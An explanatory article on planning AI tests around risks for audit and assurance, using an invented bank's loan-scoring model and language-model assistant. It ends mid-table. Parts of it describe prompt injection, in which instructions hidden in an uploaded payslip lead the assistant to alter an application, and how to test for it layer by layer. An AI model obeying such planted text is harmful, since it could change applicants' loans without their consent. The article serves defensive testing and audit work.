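# Matching AI tests to AI risks for audit and assurance

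## What it means to match tests to AI risks

To match tests to AI risks, a planner chooses tests that can produce evidence about each harm an AI system could cause, and records which tests address which harm. Auditors use this record to decide what to examine and whether the evidence is good enough. The method comes from software testing, where teams have planned their work around risk since the early 1990s, and standards bodies have since adapted it to AI.

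A *risk* is a possible harm, weighed by how likely it is and how severe it would be. A *mechanism* is a concrete way in which a risk shows itself, and is what a test can probe. A *risk-to-test map* records which tests give evidence about each risk and its mechanisms.

The example here is an invented bank that lends to households. A machine-learning model trained on the records of past borrowers scores each loan application, and the bank relies on the score to decide whether to approve the loan. An assistant built on a language model (a model that generates text) answers applicants' questions, reads the documents they upload and can edit an application. All figures for this bank are illustrative.

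### Why a list of risks and a set of scores fall short

Suppose the bank gives an auditor a register of twenty risks and a page of test results. The results show that the scoring model predicted repayment correctly for 91% of past loans and that the assistant scored 88% on a public benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. The auditor cannot tell from these documents whether the system is acceptable, because the register contains no evidence and nobody has tied the results to a harm. A model with 91% accuracy could still make most of its errors on self-employed applicants, and a benchmark of general knowledge does not test whether the assistant edits the wrong application.

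*Systems and software engineering* (2025), a joint ISO/IEC/IEEE standard, describes assurance in terms of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a true-or-false statement that a defined property stays within stated limits for a stated time, under stated conditions and with a stated uncertainty. Evidence is data such as the results of tests, inspections and simulations. The assurance argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. "The model is 91% accurate" falls well short of a claim. The bank would come closer with "over the next twelve months, the model will refuse at most 5% of the website applicants in any age band who would have repaid". An entry in a risk-to-test map is a short form of the argument, because it names the harm, the mechanism and the reason a given test bears on them.

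Judging whether a risk is acceptable also requires a limit, which no test can produce. ISO/IEC/IEEE define tolerable risk as the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. The bank's limit comes from its board, its regulator and the law, and the map specifies what that limit applies to.

Linking the two documents will show that some of the twenty risks have no test, and may show that the benchmark addresses none of the risks on the register. In *Risk-Based Testing for AI*, Stuart Reid, who convenes the ISO working group on software testing, lists as a practical benefit that a test manager can identify the untested risks at any time, so whoever releases the system accepts those risks knowingly.

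According to Reid, a passed test shows only that a feature worked for one set of inputs in one test environment. It lowers the perceived probability of failure, though never to zero, and usually leaves the severity unchanged. Some risks cannot be addressed by testing at all. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the technical specification TS 42119-2 on testing AI systems, gives the example of a shortage of trained program designers. An organisation may have to accept such a risk, transfer it or prepare a contingency plan, and a map of tests to risks should record that choice instead of listing a test that doesn't address the risk.

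### What machine learning changes for a tester

In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules and a tester compares the program's behaviour with a specification. In machine learning, an algorithm derives the behaviour from data. *Towards a Common Testing Terminology for Software Engineering and Data Science Experts* (Jöckel, Bauer and colleagues, 2021) examines how each step of software testing applies to a learned model. It covers only models trained on labelled examples, so it fits the bank's scoring model better than its assistant.

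Their comparison starts with the specification. Nobody can write down the correct output for every possible applicant, so requirements on a learned model have to be probabilistic. A tester might ask for 99.9% confidence that the true accuracy is at least 95%. If the model makes no errors, this takes 135 independent test cases, because a model with a true accuracy of 95% would get 135 in a row right less than once in a thousand attempts. If the model scores 96% on the test set, the tester needs roughly 4,500. Either way, the test cases must resemble those the system will handle in use.

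Often the tester does not know the right answer either. A test oracle is the source of information used to decide whether a test has passed or failed, and ISO/IEC's *Software and systems engineering* (2020), a technical report on testing AI-based systems, treats the lack of one as the main challenge in the field. The bank's 5% claim has this problem because the bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. As partial substitutes, testers can ask an expert, compare the system with an independently built version, or check a relation between outputs. For example, if an applicant's income rises and nothing else changes, the score should not fall. Even labelled data needs care, because "ground truth" in machine learning means the value recorded for an item, which ISO/IEC note may differ from the real one.

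Outputs can vary between runs. Once trained, the bank's scoring model will normally return the same score for the same application, but an applicant who asks the assistant the same question twice may get two different answers. One good answer is therefore weak evidence, and the tester has to repeat the question and report how often the answer is good. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for a standard on AI testing, warns that people who receive evaluation results must expect many to be probabilistic.

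The system also changes after release. Concept drift is a change in the statistical properties of the input data that makes a model perform worse. A scoring model trained on data from years of low interest rates may misjudge borrowers once rates rise, even if nobody has changed the software. If an outside supplier provides the language model behind the assistant, the supplier may replace it, and the bank's test results then describe a system that is no longer in use. NIST considers all evaluation results time-bound, especially those for AI. For the same reason, ISO/IEC call for repeating the initial model tests periodically in production.

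A failed test reveals less about a learned model than about ordinary software. A programmer can usually trace a software failure to a faulty piece of code and repair it. According to Jöckel and colleagues, a learned model has no equivalent to such a fault, so developers build a new model if the results fall short. They also need new test data, so that knowledge of the old test set does not influence the new model. Reports on such tests commonly give one aggregate figure without identifying the failed cases. An auditor should ask for the individual cases, because the aggregate figure alone will not show whether the errors fall on one group of applicants.

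Testers also can't rely on testing the system part by part. They normally test the units of a program first and then the connections between them, but NIST points out that many AI systems lack clear boundaries between units, and that the people involved each know only part of the whole. A model's developer may know little about how it is used, and the customer may know little about how it works.

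### AI-specific risks and ordinary software risks

An AI system is still software, and many of its possible failures have nothing to do with machine learning. At the bank, a web form might drop a digit from an applicant's income, the upload page might fail on some phones, or a backup might not restore. Testers have established methods for all three, such as functional, compatibility and recovery testing, and they know in advance what the correct result is.

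An appendix to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide from January 2023, describes how AI risks differ from those of traditional software. The data may not represent the setting in which people use the system, datasets can become outdated, and large pre-trained models fail in ways that are harder to predict. Existing privacy and cybersecurity frameworks still apply, but NIST judged them inadequate for harmful bias and for attacks specific to machine learning, such as working out from a model's responses whether a person's record was in its training data. The appendix also lists underdeveloped software testing standards as a problem, which TS 42119-2 has since partly addressed. NIST is now revising the framework.

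Reid sorts the risks of machine-learning systems by whether they arise in the input data, the model, or development, which covers the learning algorithm and the software tools around it. Some of these risks also occur in ordinary software, such as a defect in the programming interface, which Reid lists under the model, and security vulnerabilities in the tools, which Reid lists under development.

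The same harm can also come from either an ordinary software fault or the AI's behaviour. Suppose an applicant's stated income changes without their consent. The server may have failed to check who owned the application, an ordinary access-control fault. Or the assistant may have treated a question as an instruction, or followed text that someone planted in an uploaded document. A tester can check the server against a fixed expected result, and one failure points to code that needs repair. To test the assistant, the tester needs many varied conversations and reports how often the unwanted edit occurs. An entry reading "unauthorised changes: tested" could refer to either test, so a map of tests to risks has to specify the mechanism behind each harm. The distinction between AI-specific and ordinary risks helps in choosing a test method, but it does not show which risks matter most. An auditor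 who looked only at the AI-specific risks could miss the most damaging fault in the system.

### Testing, evaluation, audit and assurance

People often use words such as "testing" and "audit" interchangeably, although they describe different work by different parties. NIST separates testing, evaluation, verification and validation in its outline. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) is a standard for audits of how organisations run themselves, but it can be adapted to other kinds of audit.

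| Term | Meaning | Who usually does it | At the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Determining measurable characteristics by a specified, repeatable procedure | Testers and developers, sometimes an outside laboratory | A tester resubmits 500 applications with only the applicant's age changed |
| Evaluation | Determining how far something meets documented criteria, by testing or by other means such as interviews | Developers, buyers, conformity assessors | The bank compares three language models before it buys one |
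| Verification | Confirming that a system meets its specification | The developer or supplier | The supplier shows that the assistant cannot edit an application before login |
| Validation | Confirming that a system meets the needs of a particular use | The organisation that will use it | The bank checks that the scores work for its own applicants |
| Audit | Independent, documented examination of evidence against stated criteria | Internal auditors, customers, certification bodies, regulators | Internal auditors compare the test records with lending law and bank policy |
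| Assurance | Justified confidence in a claim, and the work of gathering evidence for it | Developers and operators assemble it; those who rely on the system judge it | The risk team sets out for the board why the 5% claim holds |

The supplier can verify the assistant without knowing much about the bank. Validation requires knowing how the assistant is actually used, so the bank cannot leave it to the supplier. A system may pass verification but fail validation, for instance when it fully meets a poorly chosen specification.

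Independence sets an audit apart from the rest. An auditor may run some tests, but ISO defines the core of the work as obtaining objective evidence and determining how far it fulfils the audit criteria. Those criteria can come from a standard, a law, a contract or the organisation's own policies, and the auditor needs them to judge the system rather than only describe it.

These terms are not used uniformly. In NIST's outline, evaluation is the umbrella term and testing is one method among several. ISO/IEC use "testing" more widely and include static testing, in which someone reviews an item without running it. A supplier who says they "tested the training data" may therefore mean that a colleague read through a sample. The definitions remain open at NIST, which asked for comments on all four terms when it published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) in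 August. Data scientists use "validation data" to mean the data used to compare candidate models during development, which has little to do with validation for an intended use.

The meaning of "assurance" varies too. ISO/IEC/IEEE define it as the grounds for justified confidence in a claim. *The AI Assurance Landscape* (Ward, Stanley and colleagues, 2024), from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, defines AI assurance as a process for discovering, assessing and managing risk over a system's whole life. It identifies about 50 documents on the subject and reports numerous instances of conflicting definitions. An auditor who receives an "assurance report" should check whether it defends a claim or describes a process, since a well-run process can still leave the claim unsupported.

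### Risk-based testing and its path into AI

Risk-based testing directs the most effort at the parts of a system where failure is most likely and most damaging. Testers and other stakeholders list what could go wrong, rate each risk by its likelihood and consequences, and decide which risks to treat by testing and how. They revise the ratings as results come in. A pass lowers a rating, while a defect makes the parts around it more suspect, because defects tend to cluster. Reid contrasts this with testing from requirements alone, where anything the customer forgot to ask for goes untested and a self-driving car's pedestrian avoidance is tested no more rigorously than its entertainment system. According to ISO/IEC, the two approaches can be combined, since failing to meet stakeholders' requirements is itself a major risk on most projects. The ratings are still informed guesses, however, and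 a risk that nobody thought of will probably get too little testing.

According to Reid, the approach has been mainstream for about 25 years. The ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series of general software testing standards requires it, and certification courses have taught it to well over a million testers. The series first covered AI in November 2020, in the technical report TR 29119-11, which contains guidelines but no requirements. The report is mainly for testers new to AI and is organized around the characteristics of AI systems, the difficulties these cause and the techniques available.

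TS 42119-2 followed in November 2025. The software engineering committee, which had prepared the earlier report alone, developed this one jointly with the AI committee. The new document uses risks to select the tests. It also adds two stages to the usual sequence, data quality testing and model testing, which typically fall between testing units of code and testing their integration. It also sets requirements, and anyone who wants to conform must follow the general standards for test processes and test documentation. Other parts of the series cover red teaming, in which people or programs act as adversaries to find failures, and generative text systems such as the bank's assistant.

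ISO still lists the older 2020 report as published, with its review closed, so auditors may see test plans that cite either document. A plan based on the 2020 report may list sound techniques but include no assessment of the risks those techniques are meant to address.

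## Choosing and ranking the risks

A risk-based test plan starts from a list of what could go wrong. Reid advises asking a wide variety of stakeholders, because they know about different risks. At the bank, a loan officer knows how colleagues treat the score when they are busy, and a security engineer knows what people can hide in an uploaded document, but neither is likely to think of the other's risk.

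Planners can also use a published risk taxonomy, which is an ordered list of risk classes with definitions, and check whether each entry applies to their system. Dozens of these taxonomies exist. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI risk repository* that taxonomies may use the same word for different problems, or different words for the same problem. Taxonomies also sort risks by different principles, which affects how easily a tester can derive a test from an entry.

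### How taxonomies sort risks

The most comprehensive collection, the MIT AI Risk Repository, sorts risks by the harm they lead to. Slattery and colleagues extracted 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and grouped them into seven domains, such as misinformation and human-computer interaction. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's web page for the repository, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, divides these domains into 24 subdomains. According to McCarron's *New Updates to the MIT AI Risk Repository*, MIT added nine frameworks in version 4, dated 4 December 2025.

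Sorting risks by harm identifies who could be hurt and how, which a planner needs to know to rate the consequences. But the same harm can have many causes, and a tester cannot work out what to test from an entry such as "unequal performance across groups". There are also some subdomains that a bank cannot test for. For example, no test of a loan-scoring model will produce evidence about a race between AI developers, which the repository lists under competitive dynamics.

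The repository also has a causal taxonomy, which helps with the first of these problems. It classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system caused it, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. If the bank's assistant makes an edit because it misread a question, the AI caused the edit unintentionally, so testers should look for such edits in ordinary conversations. If it makes an edit because someone planted an instruction, a human caused the edit deliberately, so testers have to devise attacks.

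A compliance team may prefer to start from existing regulations and company policies. *AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes AIR 2024, a taxonomy of risks drawn from eight government regulatory frameworks in the European Union, the United States and China and from 16 policies of nine AI companies. It has four levels, with 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories. The categories stay close to the wording of these sources, so an auditor can connect a finding to an obligation, but rules written since 2024 are missing.

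However, the wording of a rule makes a poor test specification. One of the 314 categories covers automated decisions about creditworthiness, which the bank bought or built its scoring model to inform. Zeng and colleagues test this category with prompts such as one that asks a language model to act as a bank's assistant and decide on a $50,000 loan from a client's financial profile. The model scores 1 for refusing and 0 for helping, even if it adds a disclaimer. This result may be worth knowing for the bank's assistant, which should not approve loans. It can't be used to assess the scoring model, because a fair decision and a discriminatory one would both score 0.

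China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, sorts AI risks into three classes by where they originate. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, summarises the September 2025 edition of the committee's framework in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Inherent risks come from the technology, application risks from its use, and derivative risks from its wider effects on society, such as job losses and pressure on energy supplies. The latest edition, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), keeps the three classes, although its English text calls the last one "secondary" risks.

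Knowing a risk's source helps decide who should test for it. A supplier can examine a model for inherent risks, but testing for application risks requires access to the setting where people use the model. Derivative risks, which are the effects on society, are mostly for researchers and governments to study. But one harm may have several sources. Unfair loan decisions could come from a flaw in the model or from the way the bank uses it, and SESEC lists the amplification of bias among the derivative risks. A planner looking for unfair treatment would therefore have to search all three classes.

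IBM's AI Risk Atlas follows the life cycle of a system, with headings for input, inference, output, non-technical and agentic risks (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026, *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*). This helps with scheduling, because the bank can test for input risks as soon as it has training data, before anyone trains a model. But harms can cross several stages. A lower approval rate for one group may begin in the training records and become visible only in the decisions, so a team that had finished its input tests might believe it had dealt with the problem. Galdon Clavell and colleagues add that the atlas is harder to link to legal duties because regulators organise by area of harm.

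ISO/IEC 25059, a quality model for AI systems first published in 2023, offers another starting point, the property that fails. It extends the general model of software quality with properties that matter for AI, including robustness, transparency and the user's ability to control the system. Reid describes product risks in a similar way. A car window that keeps closing on a child's head is a functional risk, and a dashboard screen that drivers cannot read in bright sunlight is a non-functional one. This is probably the most direct way to get from a risk to a test, since test types such as security and usability testing already target one quality each. But nobody can rate the consequence from an entry such as "insufficient robustness" alone, because it could mean that the bank loses money or that a family loses a home loan.

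The table shows where a planner would look for a single risk, that the assistant reveals an applicant's personal data to someone else.

| Taxonomy | Sorted by | Edition and size | Where the disclosure of personal data belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Harm | Version 4, December 2025; 7 domains, 24 subdomains, 1,725 risks | Compromise of privacy |
| AIR 2024 | Legal and policy text | 2024; 314 categories at the finest of four levels | Personally identifiable information |
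| TC260 framework | Source | Version 3.0, September 2026; 3 classes | Inherent or application risks, depending on where the leak starts |
| IBM AI Risk Atlas | Life-cycle stage | 2025; 5 headings | Output |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | Quality characteristic | 2023; a quality model without a list of risks | Security |

Galdon Clavell and colleagues conclude that no single taxonomy serves every use. A list sorted by harm is the best basis for matching tests to risks, because ranking risks requires judging their consequences. Beside each entry, the bank can then note the life-cycle stage, which determines when to test, and the quality concerned, which determines the type of test.

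Older lists can also miss newer risks. Galdon Clavell and colleagues compared 18 frameworks with their own taxonomy, which includes the risks of agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement. For those risks, they found only weak matches in the EU's AI Act and NIST's risk framework, and none in ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI in an organisation. A bank that took its list from these documents could easily overlook that its assistant can edit applications. The new TC260 framework, published after that comparison, has an appendix on managing the risks of agents.

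### How finely to divide the list

A list of risks can be too coarse to plan tests from. The OECD, for example, has five principles for AI, and a heading as broad as fairness covers several tests that have little in common. A single score for a broad heading such as hate speech can also hide differences in the results. When Zeng and colleagues asked 22 language models for hate speech, the models mostly refused if it targeted people by age, but many often complied if it targeted them by genetic information, gender or occupation.

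Very long lists create a different problem, because somebody has to consider each of the 314 categories and many of them will end up with the same test. Zeng and colleagues used the 45-category level when they compared their taxonomy with other benchmarks, because they thought finer categories might hinder accurate matching.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues at Eticas, a firm that audits AI systems, decide how broad to make each risk in their taxonomy by how it would be tested. They split a risk if assessing it would take two different methods, and merge two risks if testers would always test them together. Version 3.0.0 of the taxonomy, from July 2026, has 10 categories, 21 sub-groups and 70 subcategories. A comprehensive audit typically covers 10 to 30 of these subcategories.

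Bias and fairness is also split into sub-groups that need different methods. Auditors look for unequal outcomes by analysing decisions statistically, which requires demographic data. They look for stereotyped or demeaning portrayals by reading the system's output and consulting the communities concerned. Bias that builds up through feedback requires long-term monitoring. Environmental impact has no sub-groups because one method, a life-cycle analysis of consumption and emissions, covers the whole category.

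The bank can apply the rule to its own register. Lower approval of one group and a general decline in accuracy both involve wrong scores, but they remain separate entries because testers look for the first by comparing groups and the second by comparing periods. "The assistant reveals an address" and "the assistant reveals an income" can become one entry, since the same conversations would test both.

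However, what counts as one method is open to interpretation. Eticas puts leaks of personal data that a user typed into a conversation in the same subcategory as leaks of personal data that the model memorised in training, although its auditors test the two with different procedures and judge them by different thresholds. The rule also ties the list to the methods that testers have today. It doesn't show how broadly to define a risk that nobody knows how to test, and a planner who applied it mechanically might drop that risk.

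Galdon Clavell and colleagues developed their list of 70 subcategories from audits of more than fifty systems in twelve sectors, and they expect it to change as others use it. They classify 38 of the subcategories as "emerging" and have published only the other 32. They have also retired 25 earlier subcategories and renamed some of those that remain, so an auditor who cites the taxonomy should record the version.

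### Harms, mechanisms and causes

Catalogue entries of the right size can still be hard to test if they are different kinds of thing. Galdon Clavell and colleagues complain that catalogues list "dataset bias", "discriminatory outcomes" and "lack of team diversity" side by side. Discriminatory outcomes are a harm. The researchers classify dataset bias as a mechanism and lack of team diversity as a cause further back. A tester needs to know the harm to decide what to measure and the mechanism to decide where to look. The cause matters later, when someone has to recommend a repair.

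If the bank rated all three as separate risks, it would count one problem three times and might rank it above a more serious one that appears on the list only once. It could also mistake evidence about one entry for evidence about another. A tester might find that every group is well represented in the training data and mark bias as tested, even though a model trained on those data can still refuse more people from one group, for instance because it treats their postcodes as a sign of risk. Running the system won't show how diverse the team was, so an auditor would have to learn that from staff records or interviews.

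Eticas defines each subcategory as a harm and lists the mechanisms under it. It names four for worse outcomes among protected groups, which are groups the law shields from discrimination. People may be at a disadvantage because they belong to two such groups at once, the design may exclude people with disabilities, the service may work less well for some groups, or the system may distribute opportunities such as credit unevenly. To check for these, the bank could examine approval rates for older women, try the application form with a screen reader, test whether the assistant gives worse answers to people who write in a second language, and compare approval rates between whole groups.

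Mechanisms and causes can overlap. Galdon Clavell and colleagues call dataset bias a mechanism but give "unrepresentative training data" as an example of a cause, and the two are nearly the same. The MIT definition of unequal performance across groups also includes biased training data. For planning, an entry's exact label matters less than tracing every step from the entry to a person or organisation that suffers harm.

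The bank's register has this problem too. One entry, "unrepresentative training data", describes no harm. The bank has a good reason to keep it, because testers can examine the data while there is still time to collect more. But it should add the resulting harm, that the model misjudges kinds of applicants who are rare in the records, and link the entry to unfair treatment so that nobody treats the two risks as independent.

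### Rating likelihood and consequence

Once the entries are clear, the bank can rank them by *risk exposure*, the combined rating of a risk's likelihood and consequence. When both can be measured, exposure is one multiplied by the other. In Reid's example, a 50% chance of losing $100,000 gives an exposure of $50,000. But a business can rarely predict what a failure would cost, and developers cannot give a precise probability that software will fail, so most testers use ratings of low, medium or high for both. The business rates the consequence, and the developers rate the likelihood based on how complex the part is, whether the technology is new to them and where defects occurred before.

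The ratings mean little unless everyone uses the same definitions. In this example, a consequence of 1 is an inconvenience that the bank can put right within days, 2 is a financial loss to applicants or the bank that the bank can repair, and 3 is a serious or unlawful harm that the bank may be unable to undo. A likelihood of 1 means the bank does not expect the harm in the next twelve months, 2 means the harm could well happen, and 3 means the bank expects it unless somebody acts. Six of the twenty risks on the register serve as examples from here on. All ratings are illustrative.

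| Risk | Who suffers what | Consequence | Likelihood | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R5: Hostile instructions make the assistant alter an application | An applicant loses a loan or receives one on false terms | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| R2: Lower approval of a protected group | Members of the group are unlawfully refused credit | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| R3: Decline as applicants change | The bank lends to people who cannot repay and refuses people who can | 2 | 3 | 6 |
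| R4: Disclosure of personal data | An applicant's finances become known to a stranger | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| R1: Unrepresentative training data | The model misjudges applicants of kinds that are rare in the records | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| R6: Loan officers rely on the score unchecked | Wrong scores turn into wrong decisions that a person could have caught | 2 | 2 | 4 |

R5 comes first because anyone can upload a document, and the assistant that reads it can also edit. R3 has a high likelihood because the people who apply for loans change with the economy. Its consequence is only medium, assuming the bank would notice the missed payments and could replace the model.

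People's interests can skew how they rate risks. Reid has found that some stakeholders, especially users, consider their part of the system the most important and rate every risk in it as high, which makes the ratings useless for comparison. He asks them to use the full range of the rating scale. He also has them approve the final scores, because a customer who accepted a low rating for an area may claim it was high-risk if a defect appears there after release.

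A Delphi study is a more formal way to combine a group's views. Participants give ratings and reasons anonymously, read each other's responses, and can revise their ratings in the next round. This removes disagreements caused by misunderstood definitions and limits the influence of senior people. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran three rounds with 272 experts, who rated the 24 MIT subdomains for the five years to late 2030. Assuming no additional measures against AI risks, the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in damage.

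The bank could have eight or ten of its staff follow the same procedure, but it should not copy the ranking. The experts ranked dangerous AI capabilities and competitive dynamics highest because they were rating harm to the whole world. Saeri and colleagues note that the same technical failure can be negligible in one sector and catastrophic in another. They also describe the percentages as a summary of what experts believe, which is different from a measured frequency.

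TC260 grades risks differently. According to SESEC, version 2.0 assigns one of five levels, from low to extremely serious, based on the application scenario, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use. Version 3.0 also has an appendix on grading. An auditor can establish the three factors in version 2.0 more easily than a likelihood, and they are useful for deciding which of a company's systems to examine first. They are less useful for ranking risks within one system, such as R1, R2 and R3, which all concern the same scoring model, used for the same purpose on the same scale.

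### The limits of a risk score

Reid warns against dividing the testing budget in proportion to the scores in the table. On three-point scales, scores run from 1 to 9, but the highest risk does not warrant nine times the effort of the lowest. On five-point scales, the same two risks would score 1 and 25. Suppose the bank rates the risk of the upload page failing on some phones as 1×1, and testers spend two days on it. If testing time were proportional to score, R5 would get 18 days on the three-point scales and 50 on the five-point ones, although the risks are the same.

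According to Saeri and colleagues, ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management, advises making mitigation effort proportional to expected harm. This is compatible with Reid's point, which concerns risk scores rather than expected harm. An expected loss of $50,000 is five times an expected loss of $10,000, but a score of 9 has no unit, so a ratio between scores has no meaning. Even when losses are in dollars, testing effort need not be exactly proportional to them, because some large risks are cheap to test and some smaller ones require specialists and expensive tools.

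Reid treats the scores as a guide to the order of the risks, but even the order can depend on how the levels are numbered. If the levels are 1, 2 and 3, a risk with a high consequence and a low likelihood scores 3 (3×1) and ranks below one that is medium on both, which scores 4 (2×2). If the bank decides that a high consequence is five times as bad as a low one and numbers the consequence levels 1, 2 and 5, the first risk scores 5 and ranks above the second, which still scores 4.

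On this second numbering, R2 and R4 score 10 while R3 stays at 6, so the three-way tie in the table disappears. R5 still comes first and R1 and R6 last under any numbering that rises from low to high, because R5 has the highest rating on both factors and R1 and R6 are rated no higher than any other risk on either. An auditor can make this check in a few minutes to see which parts of a ranking follow from the ratings alone and which depend on the numbers assigned to them.

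A single rating of the consequence also hides how much the outcome could vary. A disclosure of personal data might involve one address or the finances of every applicant. Saeri and colleagues dealt with this by asking each expert to spread 100% over five levels of severity. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an online chart of the results, explains the calculation with an example. The levels run from 1 (negligible) through minor, substantial and severe to 5 (catastrophic), and in the example their probabilities are 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5%. Multiplying each level by its probability and adding up the results gives the expected severity:

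1×20% + 2×30% + 3×30% + 4×15% + 5×5% = 2.55.

The chart also gives the chance of substantial harm or worse, here 50%. Readers need this figure because an average doesn't show how likely the worst outcomes are. In the study, dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics both had a mean severity of 3.49, but the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competitive dynamics, with overlapping margins of error.

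Like the bank's scores, the average wrongly treats the steps between levels as equal. In the study, substantial harm meant a loss of $1 million to $100 million, and catastrophic harm meant a loss of more than $100 billion. A risk that is certain to cause substantial harm and a risk with equal chances of negligible and catastrophic harm both have an expected severity of 3, but the second has an expected loss of over $50 billion, at least 500 times that of the first.

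Reid suggests frequency of use as a third factor. If two features have the same rating but people use one every minute and the other once a day, a failure in the busier one will probably do more harm. This factor could separate R2 from R4 if the bank scores far more applications than the assistant has conversations, but it works only when the likelihood ratings do not already include frequency. The bank's ratings do include it, because they estimate how likely each harm is within twelve months, and heavy use raised those estimates. Multiplying by frequency would count it twice.

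The ranking still helps the bank decide what to test first and most thoroughly. Reid recommends testing the highest risks early, so that those tests are complete if the project runs out of time and developers have longer to fix the problems found. The order cannot be strict, because R1 has one of the lowest scores of the six but concerns data that testers can examine before there is a model to attack. Many teams also leave risks below a set threshold untested. That makes sense if a test would cost more than the failure, but the bank may as well check the upload page on a few phones, since that takes an afternoon.

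## How a risk-to-test map is built

After ranking its risks, the bank has to decide how to get evidence about each one. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, a specification on testing AI systems, sets out a method for this. The planner works out which part of the system each risk belongs to, decides whether testing can treat it and, if so, chooses a form of testing. The planner then records these decisions in the map.

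### From a risk to a form of testing

For risk analysis, ISO/IEC divide an AI system into six functional areas. The table shows what each area covers, with an example from the bank.

| Functional area | What it covers | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Processes | Design choices, engineering processes, oversight of decisions that rely on AI outputs | Loan officers follow wrong scores |
| AI functions | Decisions and reasoning | Applicants from one group get fewer approvals |
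| Model | The machine-readable representation of knowledge | The language model repeats personal data from its training records |
| Data | Training, validation and test data | Some kinds of borrowers are missing from the loan records |
| Inputs | Information and data that the system receives in use | An uploaded payslip contains hidden instructions |
| Outputs | Results, which connect to a wider system | The assistant tells a stranger an applicant's income |

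The area helps the planner choose the right stage and kind of test. Missing borrowers are a problem in the data, so a tester can look for them before anyone trains a model. Hidden instructions arrive with an input, so the tester needs a working assistant that reads documents. Disclosure of personal data (R4) appears twice in the table because the data can come from the model's training or from the file the assistant is reading. ISO/IEC describe allocating risks to areas, but for a risk like R4 the bank should allocate each mechanism separately.

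These areas are generic, and ISO/IEC advise planners to use the actual architecture of their system. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software*, does this for assistants like the bank's, drawing on experience with one that answers questions about clinical research software. Zhou separates a guardrail layer, which filters the model's inputs and outputs, an orchestration layer, which assembles the prompt, retrieves documents and processes the answer, and a system layer, which controls what users see and what the software logs. The bank needs a separate test at each layer for instructions hidden in a document, because the filter may miss the instruction, the orchestration code may pass the document to the model as if it were trustworthy, or the application may accept an edit without asking the applicant to confirm it.

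Next, the planner decides whether testing is the right way to treat the risk. If testing a high-scoring risk would cost too much, Reid suggests that developers reduce it by other means, such as adding a backup component, or that users do without the feature. The bank, for instance, could stop the assistant from editing applications. Testers would then only need an ordinary software test to check that the server rejects any edit from the assistant.

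ISO/IEC warn that treating one risk can cause or increase another. For example, if the assistant cannot edit, staff have to enter applicants' corrections by hand and will sometimes mistype them. A test can also cause or increase a risk. To compare approval rates between ethnic groups, the bank has to record or estimate each applicant's ethnicity, which gives it more sensitive data that could leak. The bank therefore has a reason to review its rating of R4 when it plans that test for unequal approval (R2).

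If the bank decides to test, it can combine several forms of testing:

- A test practice is a general way of organising the work. ISO/IEC suggest continuous testing for systems whose behaviour can change in production.
- A test level is a stage of testing with its own object, such as the data or the whole system.
- A test type targets one quality, such as security or how well the data represent the people concerned.
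- Static testing can be a review, for instance of a dataset, or an automated analysis of code.
- A test technique is a procedure for deriving test cases, and usually comes with a measure of how much they cover.

For a change in the kinds of people who apply (R3), the bank might choose continuous testing as the practice, model testing as the level and drift testing as the type.

Techniques from conventional testing need care when applied to AI. ISO/IEC's example is equivalence partitioning, in which a tester divides the possible inputs into classes that the system should treat alike and tests at least one case from each. With four types of employment and five regions, the bank would have 20 classes, which 20 applications could cover. This can be enough for conventional software, where the same code handles every case in a class. But the bank's model has no explicit rule for self-employed applicants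 in the north, so one correct score in that class is only weak evidence that the next will be correct. The tester therefore needs many applications per class, even though one per class already gives 100% coverage.

### Data quality testing and model testing

Testers usually test the units of a program first, then the connections between them, then the complete system, and finally whether the system is acceptable to its users. ISO/IEC place unit testing below the level of the model. At the bank, a unit test might check the function that converts monthly income to yearly income. The specification adds two levels because every such function could be correct even if the model had learned something wrong from the loan records.

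Data quality testing examines the data used to produce the model, to reduce the risk that poor data will lead to a poor model. Model testing checks whether the model performs acceptably in its intended context, and typically addresses risks such as bias and incorrect results. Data quality testing normally comes first, but a team can go back and forth between the two. If the model misjudges farmers, testers can return to the data and may find few farmers in it, or that someone recorded a year's income as a month's.

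If a system contains several models, ISO/IEC apply both levels to each one. Of its two models, the bank can do the full work only on the scoring model, because it holds the loan records behind that model. The supplier trained the language model, mostly on data the bank has never seen. The bank has to rely on the supplier's records of that data, and an auditor should check what those records contain.

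The other levels of testing are still necessary. The scoring model may do well on clean test data but give wrong scores in use because the web form drops a digit from the applicant's income. Integration and system testing can reveal this fault. But a system test that finds wrong scores may not show whether the code, the model or the data caused them, so testing only the finished system makes problems harder to trace.

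Annex C of the specification contains an example risk assessment that allocates test approaches to risks. The annex is informative, so an organisation can conform to the specification without following that allocation.

### Finding specific tests

A planner who has chosen a level still needs to find specific tests. *Risk-Based Testing for AI* (2024), published a year before the specification, lists risks of machine-learning systems and tests that may treat them. Reid groups the tests under the same three areas as the risks. The table gives a selection.

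| Area | Some of the risks | Some of the tests |
|---|---|---|
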